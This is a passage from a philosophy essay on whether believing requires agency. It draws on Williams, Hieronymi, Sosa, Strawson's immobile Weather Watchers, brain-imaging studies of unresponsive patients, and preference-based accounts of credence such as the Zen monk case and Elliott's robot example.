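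Animals are a further test, since a rabbit can't assert anything, sincerely or otherwise. Williams allowed that a rabbit that bolts at the sight of a fox mask has taken the mask for a fox, but he regarded animals' beliefs as impoverished. He thought so because we have no good way to tell whether the rabbit took the mask for a fox or only for a predator, since we supply the concept ourselves. His reason was not that rabbits can't lie. He added that a dog may take a man at the door for its master but not for the President, even if he is both. The dog understands the social conventions behind "master" no better than those behind "President", but much of what it does depends on the man's being its master, and very little on his being President.

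Williams therefore describes an animal's beliefs in terms that explain its behaviour, much as some philosophers interpret the frog's signal. The rabbit has something like a project, which is to get away, and its mistake explains why it runs. The airport machine has no projects, although it has words and the rabbit does not. If beliefs were impoverished only because their holder could not lie, the rabbit's and the machine's would be equally impoverished. Yet the rabbit, like the dog that barks up the wrong tree, seems to be mistaken in its own right in a way that the machine is not.

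### Believing at will

Williams thought that belief requires a will, but he also argued that nobody can produce a belief just by willing it. He thought this impossibility follows from what belief is, unlike the inability to blush at will, which is merely a fact about human beings.

Suppose a man could decide to believe that his flight was on time. He would know that he could do this whether or not it was on time. Williams doubted that the man could then think of what he was about to acquire as a belief, since a belief purports to represent how things are. Afterwards, he couldn't both regard it as true and know that he had acquired it at will. So he would have to think that he had not chosen any of the beliefs he had chosen. Williams concluded that the man could never know he had this power, but assumed that anyone who had it must be able to know that they did.

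*Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* raises several doubts about this argument. Some philosophers claim only that we can choose what to believe when the evidence leaves the matter open, which is a weaker claim than that we can believe things regardless of their truth. We may also be able to do some things voluntarily without being fully conscious of what we are doing, as perhaps when a baseball player hits a pitch. And people know that they can forget things, though nobody can know that he has forgotten a particular fact while it remains forgotten. This last comparison is weak, because forgetting is not an action.

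Williams had another reason. It must make sense to say that someone came to believe something about his surroundings because it is true and his senses are working. A state that he could produce at will would have no regular connection with his surroundings, and Williams thought it would hardly even be a B-state. If the airport machine could write "nine" into its memory at will, its memory would no longer be a record of when flights leave. The machine resembles a believer in this respect because it cannot choose what it registers.

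People can produce beliefs in themselves by roundabout means. Williams imagined a man whose son has apparently drowned, and who considers asking a hypnotist to make him believe that the boy is alive. If the man wants his son to be alive, the plan makes no sense, because hypnosis won't bring that about. If he only wants relief from his misery, the plan is coherent but deeply irrational. He would also have to get rid of every other belief that pointed to his son's death, and there might be no end to them.

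In Williams's account, then, the will governs only whether a person expresses a belief, not whether she has it. This is consistent, but it means that the machine acquires its states in much the same way as we acquire our beliefs and differs from us only in what happens to them afterwards. Functionalists can accept that this difference matters, but they would still ask why the ability to misreport a state should matter more than the ability to reason from it.

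### Believing as an exercise of agency

Other philosophers find agency in believing itself. In *Responsibility for Believing*, Hieronymi (2008) starts from the fact that we hold people responsible for their beliefs even though they can't believe at will. Someone can be unreasonable, or even spiteful, in what she believes about a friend. To explain this, Hieronymi extends Anscombe's idea that a certain question "Why?" applies to intentional actions. The question applies even when the answer is "For no reason", just as "How much money is in your pocket?" applies to someone whose pocket is empty, though not to someone who has no pocket. Hieronymi suggests that "Why did you do it?" applies when a person has settled the question of whether to do it. Similarly, to believe that the flight leaves at nine is to have settled the question of whether it does, so we can ask the believer for her reasons.

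This also lets Hieronymi explain why we can't believe at will. Someone may rearrange her furniture to save space, to spite her husband or to relieve her boredom, because any reason that makes an action seem worthwhile can settle whether to do it. She may think that believing her flight is on time would calm her nerves, but this shows only that the belief would be good to have. It doesn't bear on whether the flight is on time, which is the question a believer has to settle. If she takes a pill that gives her the belief, her action is bringing the belief about, not believing it. Unlike Williams's main argument, this explanation doesn't assume anything about what people must know of their own powers.

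Hieronymi also uses "will" in an older and broader sense, for a person's outlook on what is true, what is important and what to do. A person's beliefs are part of her will in this sense, so it no longer seems odd that belief involves the will even though the will can't produce it. But we can't use this account to find out whether the airport machine believes anything. Suppose a passenger asks why the flight will be late, and the machine prints its record of the incoming aircraft. The passenger's question applies in the relevant sense only if the machine has settled whether the flight will be late, even though the printed record looks like a reason. Hieronymi says that settling a question is believing, rather than a further event that accompanies belief, so we would already have to know whether the machine had beliefs to know whether the passenger's question applied.

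McHugh (2017), in *Attitudinal control*, argues that we control both our beliefs and our intentions by revising them directly for reasons. He considers this control more fundamental, in important respects, than our voluntary control over our actions. If so, the ability to act well or badly depends partly on an ability we also use when we change our minds about facts.

Matthew Boyle (2011), in *Active Belief*, denies that we control our beliefs mainly by doing things to them. He says that this picture would make us responsible for our beliefs in something like the way we are responsible for looking after a bicycle (quoted in Hunter, *The Metaphysics of Responsible Believing*). Hieronymi similarly holds that her beliefs are her present view of how things are, and that they don't sit in her mind as last week's lecture sits on her hard drive. Boyle concludes that we exercise agency in holding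 beliefs, as well as in forming or changing them, and that beliefs are "themselves our acts". His *‘Making up Your Mind’ and the Activity of Reason* calls the beliefs of a rational creature "acts of reason".

Ernest Sosa (2009), in *Knowing full well*, treats belief as a kind of performance, like an archer's shot. A belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if it comes from the believer's skill, and apt if it is true because of that skill. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Performance Epistemology* describes these as merits that any performance can have. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because it hits the target thanks to the second gust rather than the archer's skill. Similarly, an expert birdwatcher might mistake a lifelike model for a heron and conclude that there is a heron in the reeds, when a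 real one happens to be hiding behind the model. Her belief is accurate and adroit but not apt, and Sosa holds that even the most basic kind of knowledge is apt belief.

On this view, an astronomer who works out an orbit while lying in bed has already done something well or badly. She may also do well to reach no conclusion. This is awkward for Sosa, because someone who suspends belief makes no attempt at the truth. He answers that a believer must also judge whether the risk of error is low enough to make an attempt worthwhile. This judgment resembles the reticence that Williams thought a believer needs, but it concerns what to believe rather than what to say.

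The airport machine's states can also be true because of how they came about, which is close to what Sosa means by aptness. But a good clock also performs well, and it is not an agent. Sosa considers a thermostat that turns on the air conditioning in a cold room because a nearby torch is heating it. He says it has a reason to do this only metaphorically, if for no other reason than that human motivation is vastly more complex. This leaves it unclear how much complexity, or what else, a machine would need to have a reason in the literal sense.

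In *The Routledge Handbook of Virtue Epistemology*, Sosa gives a version of his view in which the will has a larger part. He describes a judgement as an intentional attempt to get a question right by affirming an answer. A lasting belief of this kind, which he calls a judgmental belief, is on his view a policy of affirming that answer, and he compares it to the long action of street performers who pose as statues. He thinks this explains how Descartes could propose to give up all such beliefs at once by an act of will. But much of what people believe seems to be of another kind. For example, a man who stopped affirming that fire burns would presumably still keep his hand out of it.

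### Whether a state can be an act

Many philosophers resist calling belief an act because a belief lasts through sleep without any effort from the believer. A performer posing as a statue, by contrast, has to keep himself still, and he stops performing if he falls asleep. Most philosophers therefore regard belief as a state. Matthew Chrisman, whom Hunter quotes, suspects Boyle of confusing believing with activities people perform, such as investigating a subject.

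Yet a believer's agency can't be limited to the moment when she forms a belief. Keeling (2023), in *Accounting for doxastic agency*, notes that we form many beliefs without deliberating, and that someone who hears new evidence can't excuse an old belief by saying she formed it a while ago. Keeling compares Tom, who wrongly believes that a meeting starts at noon, with Beth, who misses a meeting because of a headache. Tom's colleagues can criticise him for his belief, whereas Beth's might criticise her for not taking paracetamol, but not for being in pain. On Keeling's account, Tom has agency over his belief, even if the belief itself is a state, because he is disposed to reason in ways that form or sustain it and is aware of this as reasoning about what to believe.

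Hunter objects that calling belief an activity wouldn't make the believer its agent, since digestion is also an activity and people aren't the agents of their digestion. He thinks that a person who makes up her mind causes herself to believe something, but not through a separate act of judgement that later produces the belief. Similarly, buying a book is a way of coming to own it, not a separate act that later results in owning it. Koziolek, in *Belief as an Act of Reason*, finds an ambiguity in Boyle's position. An "act of reason" could mean a rational activity, which belief is not, or a state that actualises a person's rational capacities, which belief could be.

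If belief is a state, a believer need not be doing anything at the time. But she may have reasoned carelessly in forming the belief, or may fail to reconsider it when she should, and she can do either without moving. This doesn't show that every believer can reason or reconsider well or badly. Boyle attributes control over belief to cognitively mature human beings, and Keeling allows that infants and penguins may exercise only a more minimal control, for which nobody would criticise them. Neither claim implies that infants have no beliefs. This kind of agency seems to belong only to reflective believers.

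The airport machine is harder to classify because it derives some of its states from others. Suppose it registers one late aircraft and concludes that every flight will be late. The reasoning has gone badly, but Hunter's point about digestion also applies here, since the reasoning may be only a process that occurs in the machine and not something the machine does. Giving the machine the ability to lie about its conclusion would not settle whether it had drawn that conclusion itself.

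## Believers who cannot move: the Weather Watchers and unresponsive patients

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the British philosopher Galen Strawson imagined creatures called the Weather Watchers, which he described as having beliefs. They live rooted to the ground, and are intelligent, conscious and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions and desires, and they understand that they inhabit a world of objects in space. But unlike the airport machine, which can print its conclusions, they lack the physiology for any sort of behaviour. They have no disposition to behave, and nobody else could observe any effect of their mental lives. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, who discuss the case in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017), call one of the creatures Wendy.

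Suppose Wendy sees a grey cloud, takes it for a snow cloud and looks forward to snow, and then it rains. She seems to have been wrong about the cloud, but she hasn't acted badly, because she has never done anything. If Wendy is possible, something can have true or false beliefs without being able to act well or badly.

### What the case is aimed at

Philosophical behaviourism, as Stout states it, is the view that being in a certain state of mind is being disposed to behave in a certain way. Its critics used to cite spartans, who feel pain but never moan or groan. *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* replies that most behaviourists claimed only that pain makes some discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave, not that everyone in pain behaves in the same obvious way. A spartan might choose the softer chair when he thinks he is alone. This reply doesn't work for Wendy, because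 she has no dispositions to behave that a state of mind could alter.

Few philosophers now call themselves behaviourists, but Strawson thought that many had kept the central assumption. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, says that Strawson called this "neobehaviourism", and that its hallmark is treating desires as inseparable from dispositions to overt, public action. One example is the action-based theory of desire, which holds that to want a mango is to be disposed to do whatever you believe is likely to get you one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) calls this the most widely held theory. Strawson preferred to connect desire with feeling. On his view, a person wants snow because it would please them.

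If having beliefs or desires consisted even partly in being disposed to behave, a creature that had them without any such disposition would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. Wendy doesn't seem to be a contradiction, so having beliefs and desires must consist in something else. This argument threatens theories that define belief by behaviour, including traditional dispositional accounts and perhaps Dennett's. It has less force against teleosemantics if, as Papineau suggests, that theory is a discovery about how representation works in the actual world. A teleosemanticist can grant that Wendy is conceivable and still doubt that anything like her could exist. Expecting a frost never helped a Weather Watcher survive it, so natural selection would not have favoured true beliefs about frost over false ones.

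The case doesn't show that a machine without experience could have beliefs. In *‘Mental’*, another chapter of the same book, Strawson holds that only a being capable of experience can believe anything. On his view, a man in a dreamless sleep still believes that water is wet, because he has all the equipment for experience and needs only to wake. A machine without experience believes nothing, even if it sorts circles from squares by processes very like those in a human brain. Strawson presents this as an intuition, not an argument. He therefore requires a believer to be capable of experience rather than action, and the airport machine presumably fails that requirement too.

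### Dispositions that can never show

One reply is that Wendy, like a person with paralysis, has dispositions to act that her body blocks. Milligan, who mostly sides with Strawson, agrees that a paralysed person keeps her dispositions and remains an agent, and adds that her situation is frustrating partly because those dispositions lead to no action. But the paralysed person has lost the use of a body that once carried out her decisions, whereas Wendy never had such a body.

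Strawson answers that the conditions for triggering a disposition may not include turning the thing into an agent, and Milligan adopts this rule. Under it, a filing cabinet is not disposed to fetch an umbrella just because it would do so if someone fitted it with legs, cameras and a computer. Similarly, Wendy might do many things if she had limbs and a nervous system to move them, but under this rule we can't infer her present dispositions from that.

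Milligan proposes also ruling out changes in what someone thinks desirable or in what she thinks would bring it about. Otherwise, he says, we could credit Gandhi with a disposition to commit mass murder, since he might have killed people if he had come to think it right. Gandhi had at most a disposition to acquire a murderous disposition. Some of Strawson's commentators regard this distinction as a quibble, and Milligan's *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* cites Smith (1998) in this connection. But the distinction matters when we describe people's characters, because we blame a man for being murderous, not for the fact that different convictions would have made him murderous.

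Döring and Eker defend the connection between desire and action without disputing that Wendy can never act. They hold that anyone who wants something is disposed to do what she takes to be conducive to it, where doing includes mental acts such as imagining. They then argue that a disposition can exist even though nothing could possibly make it show. Suppose that Wendy longs for snow and dislikes rain. Compare two statements about her:

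1. If Wendy thought that imagining snow would help to bring snow, and if she could make herself imagine things, she would imagine snow.
2. If Wendy thought that imagining rain would help to bring rain, and if she could make herself imagine things, she would imagine rain.

The first seems true and the second false. But Wendy can't possibly make herself imagine anything, so both statements begin with something impossible. On Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis's standard theory of such conditionals, that would make both trivially true. Döring and Eker reject this part of the theory. They think the statements differ because of which dispositions Wendy has now and which she lacks.

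This explains why Wendy differs from the filing cabinet, which has no present feature that favours fetching an umbrella over leaving it behind. But Strawson can accept the first statement and say it is true because Wendy longs for snow. Her longing would then explain what she would do, and we wouldn't need to suppose that it consists in a disposition to do it. The two statements don't settle which explanation is right.

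Döring and Eker deny that Wendy desires snow. They hold that a person cannot desire something if she is sure that nothing she could do would contribute to it, and the Weather Watchers know that they cannot influence the weather. Wendy therefore only wishes for snow, as someone might wish that Mozart had lived into his seventies, though on their view wishes also involve inclinations to act. Milligan thinks that such attitudes can be full desires. A man may not care what some stuff on a distant planet is made of, yet want very much for it to be water because his best friend has staked his career on the claim.

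### Whether the defence carries over to belief

Döring and Eker's defence is about desire, but we can construct a similar pair of statements for belief. Suppose Wendy believes a storm is coming from the west. If she wanted to stay dry and could move, she would shelter on the east side of a boulder and not the west. She would choose that side because of her belief, so if unmanifestable dispositions are legitimate, her belief can involve one.

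Belief has no counterpart to the condition that turned Wendy's desire into a wish. People can believe things they know they can do nothing about, such as that the sun will eventually die. So although Wendy's helplessness may cast doubt on whether she really desires snow, it gives no reason to doubt that she believes the storm is coming.

Belief also depends less on dispositions to act. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Eric Schwitzgebel compares believing there is beer in the fridge to being hot-tempered, which means fitting a stereotype made up of many dispositions. A hot-tempered man is disposed to feel frustration as well as to express it. Wendy could have the inner dispositions that many dispositionalists now count towards belief, such as those to feel surprise and draw conclusions, without having dispositions to act.

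The defence therefore does carry over, but it leaves very little of the claim that believers must be able to act, because Wendy can meet the requirement without ever having been able to do anything. For an instrument that only records, there may be no true statements about what it would do if it could act. Wendy would shelter to the east because she understands what storms do and would choose accordingly. If we gave a recorder legs and a wish to stay dry, what it did would depend on how the engineer wired them in.

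### Borrowed minds and mental acts

Another objection is that we can conceive of the Weather Watchers only by attributing our own psychology to them. When we imagine Wendy, we probably imagine ourselves standing still on a hillside. We know what distance is partly from having walked, and what a storm is partly from having run for cover. Strawson stipulates that the Weather Watchers conceive of an objective, spatial world, but that doesn't show that a creature that had never moved could acquire such a conception.

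An experiment with kittens gives this objection a little support. *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963) describes kittens that Richard Held and Alan Hein reared in the dark except for some hours in a striped drum. One kitten of each pair walked around the drum in a harness, and its movements carried the other in a small gondola, so both saw much the same things. Unlike the passengers, the walkers later put out their paws to meet an approaching surface and avoided an apparent drop. But these tests measure whether sight guides movement, so they don't show whether the passengers failed to see the drop or saw it and didn't know what to do about it.

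In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley thinks the case succeeds against the idea that wanting is a disposition to act, but he objects to Strawson's own account of desire. Strawson warned functionalists not to assume that every creature that wants things is motivated to pursue them, as people are. Roughley replies that Strawson may also be generalising from human psychology when he assumes that every creature that wants things can feel pleasure. He imagines Disaffected Weather Watchers, who feel neither pleasure nor displeasure but still set standards for the weather, in the spirit of "Let it snow", and note whether it meets them. He argues that we can't take away their beliefs as well, since nobody can want something to be the case without some conception of things being the case. He thinks belief arguably doesn't depend on wanting.

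Defenders of agency can also say that Wendy acts in thought. She turns her attention to a cloud, compares it with yesterday's and works out whether it will bring snow. If so, she is an agent who can reason well or badly, though she affects nothing outside her head. But Döring and Eker report that Strawson rules this out too, by stipulating that the Weather Watchers undergo mental episodes but cannot initiate any.

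This makes Wendy harder to imagine, though perhaps not much harder, because much human thinking also happens without anyone deciding on it. Someone who hears thunder expects rain before she has considered the matter. In *Mental Ballistics* (2003), Strawson argued that even when people deliberately think about a problem, they mostly set their minds to it and then wait for something to occur to them. It might still occur to a creature that could never set its mind to anything that it was wrong about the cloud. But it could not check, and a philosopher who ties belief to answerability would say that it could not be at fault for failing to. On Hieronymi's broad view of agency, however, Wendy settles the question of whether it will snow by coming to believe that it will, so her case is not an example of belief without agency.

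### Patients who follow instructions without moving

Strawson's opponents can argue that his imaginary creatures are impossible, so a real example would help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that his examples might include people whose neurological injuries have removed their dispositions to act. The closest well-studied cases are patients with severe brain injuries who show no response at the bedside.

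A patient in a vegetative state sometimes has her eyes open but shows no sign of being aware of herself or her surroundings. If a doctor asks her to squeeze a hand and nothing happens, she may not have understood, or she may have been unable to squeeze. Researchers try to distinguish these cases by recording her brain activity as they give her instructions, which can reveal a response even if she doesn't move. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which reflect how active the nearby nerve cells are. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up small voltages through electrodes on the scalp. In a typical EEG test, a recorded voice repeatedly tells the patient to keep opening and closing her hand, and then to stop. A computer program then classifies the recordings by which instruction she had heard. If it does so reliably better than chance, the patient is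 probably trying to comply.

Adrian Owen and colleagues reported the first clear case in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2006). Their patient was a 23-year-old woman who had met the criteria for the vegetative state for five months after a road accident. While she lay in an fMRI scanner, they asked her to imagine either playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her home. The tennis instruction produced activity in the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements, and the home instruction did so in regions that people use to recognise places and find their way. The researchers could not distinguish her responses from those of healthy volunteers.

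Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have triggered the activity automatically. Owen and colleagues replied that the activity lasted for the full 30 seconds of each imagining period, until the instruction to rest. A brief reflex to a word would not explain this. They also replied that sentences that merely mentioned tennis produced no similar activity in a healthy volunteer.

In *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness* (2010), Martin Monti and colleagues gave the same two tasks to 54 patients. Of these, 23 were in a vegetative state and 31 were in a minimally conscious state, meaning they showed slight or inconsistent signs of awareness. Five patients produced the right patterns of brain activity. Further bedside testing found some sign of awareness in three of the five, but none in the other two.

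The researchers then asked one of the five patients yes-or-no questions about his life, telling him to imagine tennis for one answer and his home for the other. He correctly answered yes when asked whether his father's name was Alexander, and no when asked whether it was Thomas. He answered five of six questions correctly, and on the sixth the scan showed no clear response. Nobody managed to communicate with him at the bedside. His answers are better evidence of belief than the imagery alone, since they depended on what he took to be true about his family.

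Larger studies give some idea of how common such patients are. In *Detection of Brain Activation in Unresponsive Patients with Acute Brain Injury* (2019), Jan Claassen and colleagues used EEG in intensive care and found signs of command-following in 16 of 104 patients. Half of the 16 began to follow commands visibly before they left hospital, compared with 26 per cent of the others. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), Yelena Bodien and colleagues combined fMRI and EEG data from 353 adults at six centres. Of the 241 who showed no visible response to commands, 60 (about a quarter) followed instructions according to fMRI, EEG or both.

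The same study tested 112 patients who did respond visibly to commands, and the recordings detected command-following in only 43 of them. The tests therefore miss many people who can follow commands, perhaps because the tasks require sustained attention, so a negative result is weak evidence about whether a patient has beliefs. False positives are also possible. In 2011, Damian Cruse and colleagues reported that EEG had detected command-following in three of 16 vegetative patients, but Andrew Goldfine and colleagues reanalysed the data and argued that the statistical method was unsound. The one-in-four figure comes from patients enrolled by specialist centres, and the proportion may differ elsewhere.

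Some patients may also move without anyone noticing. For *Computer Vision Detects Covert Voluntary Facial Movements in Unresponsive Brain Injury Patients* (2025), Xi Cheng and colleagues filmed the faces of 37 patients as they heard simple commands. Software that tracked tiny skin movements detected patients opening their eyes on command about four days before clinicians did.

### What these patients can still do

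The man who answered questions about his father clearly had beliefs, even though he couldn't move. Any theory that makes belief depend on present bodily behaviour is therefore false, unless it counts what he would do if he recovered. But unlike Wendy, he had spent years acting on his beliefs. Even in the scanner he was doing something, since he had to understand each question, remember which image stood for which answer, and keep imagining it until it was time to rest. Owen and colleagues described another patient's cooperation as "a clear act of intention".

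Patients who can't move may also go on wanting things. Ujwal Chaudhary and colleagues (2022) worked with a man who, because of motor neurone disease, could no longer make any reliable voluntary movement, even with his eyes. He learned to raise or lower the pitch of a tone through electrodes in his motor cortex, and used this to choose letters as a computer read them out. Some of the messages he spelled out were requests for soup.

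The command-following tests can detect a believer only if she does what she is asked, so they could never detect one who did nothing, even in thought. Lorina Naci and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *A Common Neural Code for Similar Conscious Experiences in Different Individuals* (2014). They showed a shortened Alfred Hitchcock film to healthy viewers and two unresponsive patients. In the film, a small boy puts bullets in a real revolver and plays with it, unaware of the danger. In one patient, who had been unresponsive for 16 years, activity in the frontal and parietal regions of the brain rose and fell with the plot much as it did in the healthy viewers. He had apparently understood that the gun was dangerous, though he had been asked only to watch. But he too had acted in the past, and following a film may involve directing one's attention.

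A person paralysed since before birth would be a closer match for Wendy. If such a person could learn what storms are by watching and listening, she would show that someone can have beliefs without ever having acted with her body. She might still direct her attention and reason, and she would have inherited a kind of brain that evolved as it did because it guided her ancestors' movements. The Weather Watchers have no ancestors that moved, and nobody has found a real creature like them.

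## A monk with no preferences: degrees of belief and choice

In 1926 Frank Ramsey wrote that the degree of a belief is, roughly, "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and measure it from 0 (certain that something is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Someone whose credence in rain is 0.9 will go to more trouble to bring an umbrella than someone whose credence is 0.2.

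Wendy could never carry an umbrella, but she would rather have snow than rain. Ramsey's idea could apply to her if it concerns what a person would rather have, whether or not she can choose it. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, defends theories of this sort, which he calls preference-centric. In these theories, the connection between credence and preference has a special role in explaining what credences are and why we can measure them with numbers. Someone with no preferences is a harder case for them.

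### The betting formula

Suppose a friend offers Sally a ticket that pays £30 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. How much she values the ticket should depend on how much she values the prize and how confident she is of rain. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, makes this exact. It weights the utility of each possible result, which is how much she values it, by her credence that it will come about. If U stands for utility and P for credence, then

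U(ticket) = P(rain) × U(£30) + P(no rain) × U(nothing)

Her credences in rain and in no rain should add up to 1, so we can write 1 − P(rain) in place of P(no rain). Subtracting U(nothing) from both sides then gives

U(ticket) − U(nothing) = P(rain) × (U(£30) − U(nothing))

and dividing gives the betting formula:

P(rain) = (U(ticket) − U(nothing)) / (U(£30) − U(nothing))

Sally's credence in rain is how far up the scale from losing to winning she places the ticket. If her utility is 10 for getting nothing, 40 for winning £30 and 30 for the ticket, her credence is (30 − 10) / (40 − 10), or 2/3. The units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature, so doubling every utility and adding 5 gives 25, 85 and 65 but leaves her credence at 2/3.

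The formula would be of little use if we had to know Sally's credences before we could find her utilities. Ramsey avoided this by starting with something like the toss of a coin, whose result doesn't matter to her in itself. If she is indifferent between getting £30 on heads and nothing on tails and getting the reverse, her credence in heads is 1/2. A guaranteed gift that she values as much as this gamble must then have a utility halfway between that of nothing and that of £30. We can divide the utility scale as finely as we like by repeating the procedure with new end points.

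The formula is still a poor definition of credence. In *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) describe a man who is fairly confident that he will fall asleep tonight but might lie awake if he had bet on it, so he would pay less for the bet than his confidence suggests. The offer of a bet can also change someone's mind, because the person offering it may know something they don't. Ramsey had noticed this problem, and compared it to measuring an electric field by introducing a charge that alters it. Elliott agrees that the formula is not a definition, but he thinks it gets something fundamentally right, since most rivals to expected utility theory keep it or something close to it.

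### The Zen monk

Now suppose Sally doesn't care about money, so winning and losing both have a utility of 10. The ticket also has a utility of 10, however confident she is of rain. The formula becomes (10 − 10) / (10 − 10), or 0/0, which is undefined. Any credence from 0 to 1 would fit her attitude to the ticket equally well. We could try again with a prize she does care about, but there would be no such prize for a person who cared about nothing.

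In *What are degrees of belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek describe a Zen Buddhist monk who gazes across a valley and believes that the mountain on the other side is Everest and not K2. He is indifferent among all things, so there is no point in asking him to bet on it. They argue that if such a monk is conceivable, every account that ties the concept of degree of belief to preference is false. They also reject accounts that reduce degree of belief to betting or merely use betting to measure it. They conclude that we should take degree of belief as a primitive concept, which our best theory of rational belief and decision uses without defining it in other terms.

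One might doubt that the monk is conceivable, since he would surely rather see suffering end than be kicked in the shins. *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (Christensen 2001) makes a person like him easier to imagine. We all care about some things more than others, and we can imagine caring less and less about more and more things until we have no preferences left. It doesn't seem that we would lose all our beliefs as well. This argument is persuasive, but it starts from an ordinary person who acquired beliefs while she still cared about things, so it shows only that belief might outlast preference, not that it could arise without it.

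### Why present preferences were never the whole account

Elliott is willing to grant that the monk is conceivable, but thinks the example proves less than its inventors claim. He imagines two such monks, Zee and Zed, with different credences. For example, Zee's credence that the mountain is Everest might be 0.6 and Zed's 0.7. On expected utility theory, people's preferences among their options depend on their credences and their basic desires, which are their preferences among the possible outcomes. (Some other theories add their attitudes to risk.) Zee and Zed have no basic desires, so both are indifferent among all their options and can't be told apart by their preferences. According to Elliott, the monk shows only that a person's present preferences don't always settle what his credences are.

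The same gap can appear in people who want a great deal. Suppose Sally would rather have a ticket that pays £30 if it rains than one that pays £30 if it doesn't. This fits any credence in rain above 1/2. Suppose also that someone will draw a ball from a bag of ten, numbered 1 to 10, and she thinks each ball is equally likely. She prefers the rain ticket to one that pays £30 on balls 1 to 6, but she prefers a ticket that pays £30 on balls 1 to 7 to the rain ticket. Her credence in rain must then be between 0.6 and 0.7. Her preferences would determine it exactly only if they covered more and more finely divided lotteries, and few people have that many preferences.

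Decision theorists study such questions by proving representation theorems. A representation theorem shows that if preferences meet certain conditions, some combination of credences and utilities would produce exactly those preferences. One common condition is that anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. A uniqueness theorem shows when only one set of credences could produce the preferences.

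A unique set of credences usually requires much stronger conditions. One is that the person prefers something to something else, which excludes the monk but does not ensure uniqueness in many other cases. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem also requires the person to have preferences among all possible ways of assigning outcomes to states of the world. Sally would have to rank even an option that gave her a sunny picnic if it rained. The decision theorist James Joyce described the way these theories obtain unique credences as mostly "smoke and mirrors". Elliott uses the term "non-denominational monks" for cases where someone's preferences, trivial or not, fit more than one set of credences.

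Even a uniqueness theorem assumes a particular way of combining credences and utilities. Lyle Zynda pointed out that, without this assumption, the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. For example, we could replace each of Sally's credences with its square, so that 2/3 becomes 4/9 and 1/3 becomes 1/9, and suppose that she takes the square root before weighing her options. Her preferences would be the same, although her credences in rain and in no rain would add up to 5/9. We have good reasons to choose the ordinary description, such as its simplicity, but her preferences alone don't favour it.

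Elliott argues that few philosophers who connected credence with preference thought that present preferences alone determine a person's credences. Ramsey called a belief's degree a causal property of the belief, which implies that the belief helps to produce preferences and is distinct from them. He also allowed that people can have incoherent credences, which his theorem does not cover. His 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* replaces this psychological reading of credence with one that treats it as a consistency condition on the theory that we maximise expected utility. Savage regarded his theory as highly idealised. Patrick Maher, a more recent defender of the connection, calls credences a device for interpreting a person's preferences, but does not say that fit with those preferences is the only test of a good interpretation.

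This shows that the earlier writers did not hold an implausible view. But anyone who still wants to link the monk's degrees of belief to choice has to explain how they are connected when he never chooses one thing over another because he prefers it.

### Interpreting the monk

Lewis (1974), in a paper with the same title as Davidson's *Radical Interpretation*, imagined an interpreter who knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl. These include his history and what would cause what in him. The interpreter has to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from these facts, using two main principles:

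- The Rationalisation Principle favours beliefs and desires that would make Karl's behaviour rational. If he carries an umbrella under a clear sky, he may expect rain and want to stay dry.
- The Principle of Charity favours credences that would be reasonable given the evidence Karl has met with in his life. It also favours desires that make sense for the kind of being he is and the life he has led.

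Lewis later added that a good interpretation should fit how Karl's preferences would change if he learned new things. This does not help with Zee and Zed, who would have no preferences no matter what they learned. An interpreter could use the principle of charity to tell them apart if Zed had studied a map and Zee had only heard a rumour. But Elliott supposes that the monks have led similar lives and had the same evidence, and still have slightly different credences. If the evidence supports only one credence, at least one monk is irrational. Elliott accepts this because a theory of what credences are should also cover irrational people.

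Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, gave up interpreting Karl in isolation. He compared Karl to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In a 58C, a certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 stored in register 17 because of how that state affects the machine's operation. Lewis held that a defective 58C in the same state also has that number in register 17, even if the state has different effects in it, because it is still a 58C. Similarly, Karl may believe that he is a fool because he is in the state that plays the role of that belief in most human beings, even if it doesn't play that role in him.

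On this account, the monk can have beliefs. If his brain is in the state that makes ordinary people cross the valley when they want to climb Everest, he believes that Everest is over there, although he has no wish to go. As in the lenient position on belief and agency, someone can count as a believer because of the kind of being he is. Oddly, what the monk believes then depends partly on what happens in other people. Lewis acknowledged that this conflicts with our sense that a person's mental states are intrinsic to him, but he thought it a reasonable compromise because a theory must also allow for exceptional people.

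### Keeping the credences and changing the desires

Elliott proposes asking what Zee and Zed would prefer if they kept their credences but acquired desires. He explains the idea with a robot called Robo, designed to follow a decision theory much like expected utility theory. Its head has two compartments, labelled "bel" and "des", and each can be in many different states. Observers can see everything inside Robo, but they can't infer its credences from its behaviour alone, because different combinations of states often produce the same behaviour. They can work out its credences as follows.

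1. They keep "bel" in one state, work through all the possible states of "des", and record the preferences that Robo would have in each case.
2. They do the same for every other state of "bel".
3. For every possible set of credences, they work out which preferences it would produce when combined with each possible set of desires, according to the decision theory.
4. They match each state of "bel" with the set of credences that would produce the same full range of preferences.

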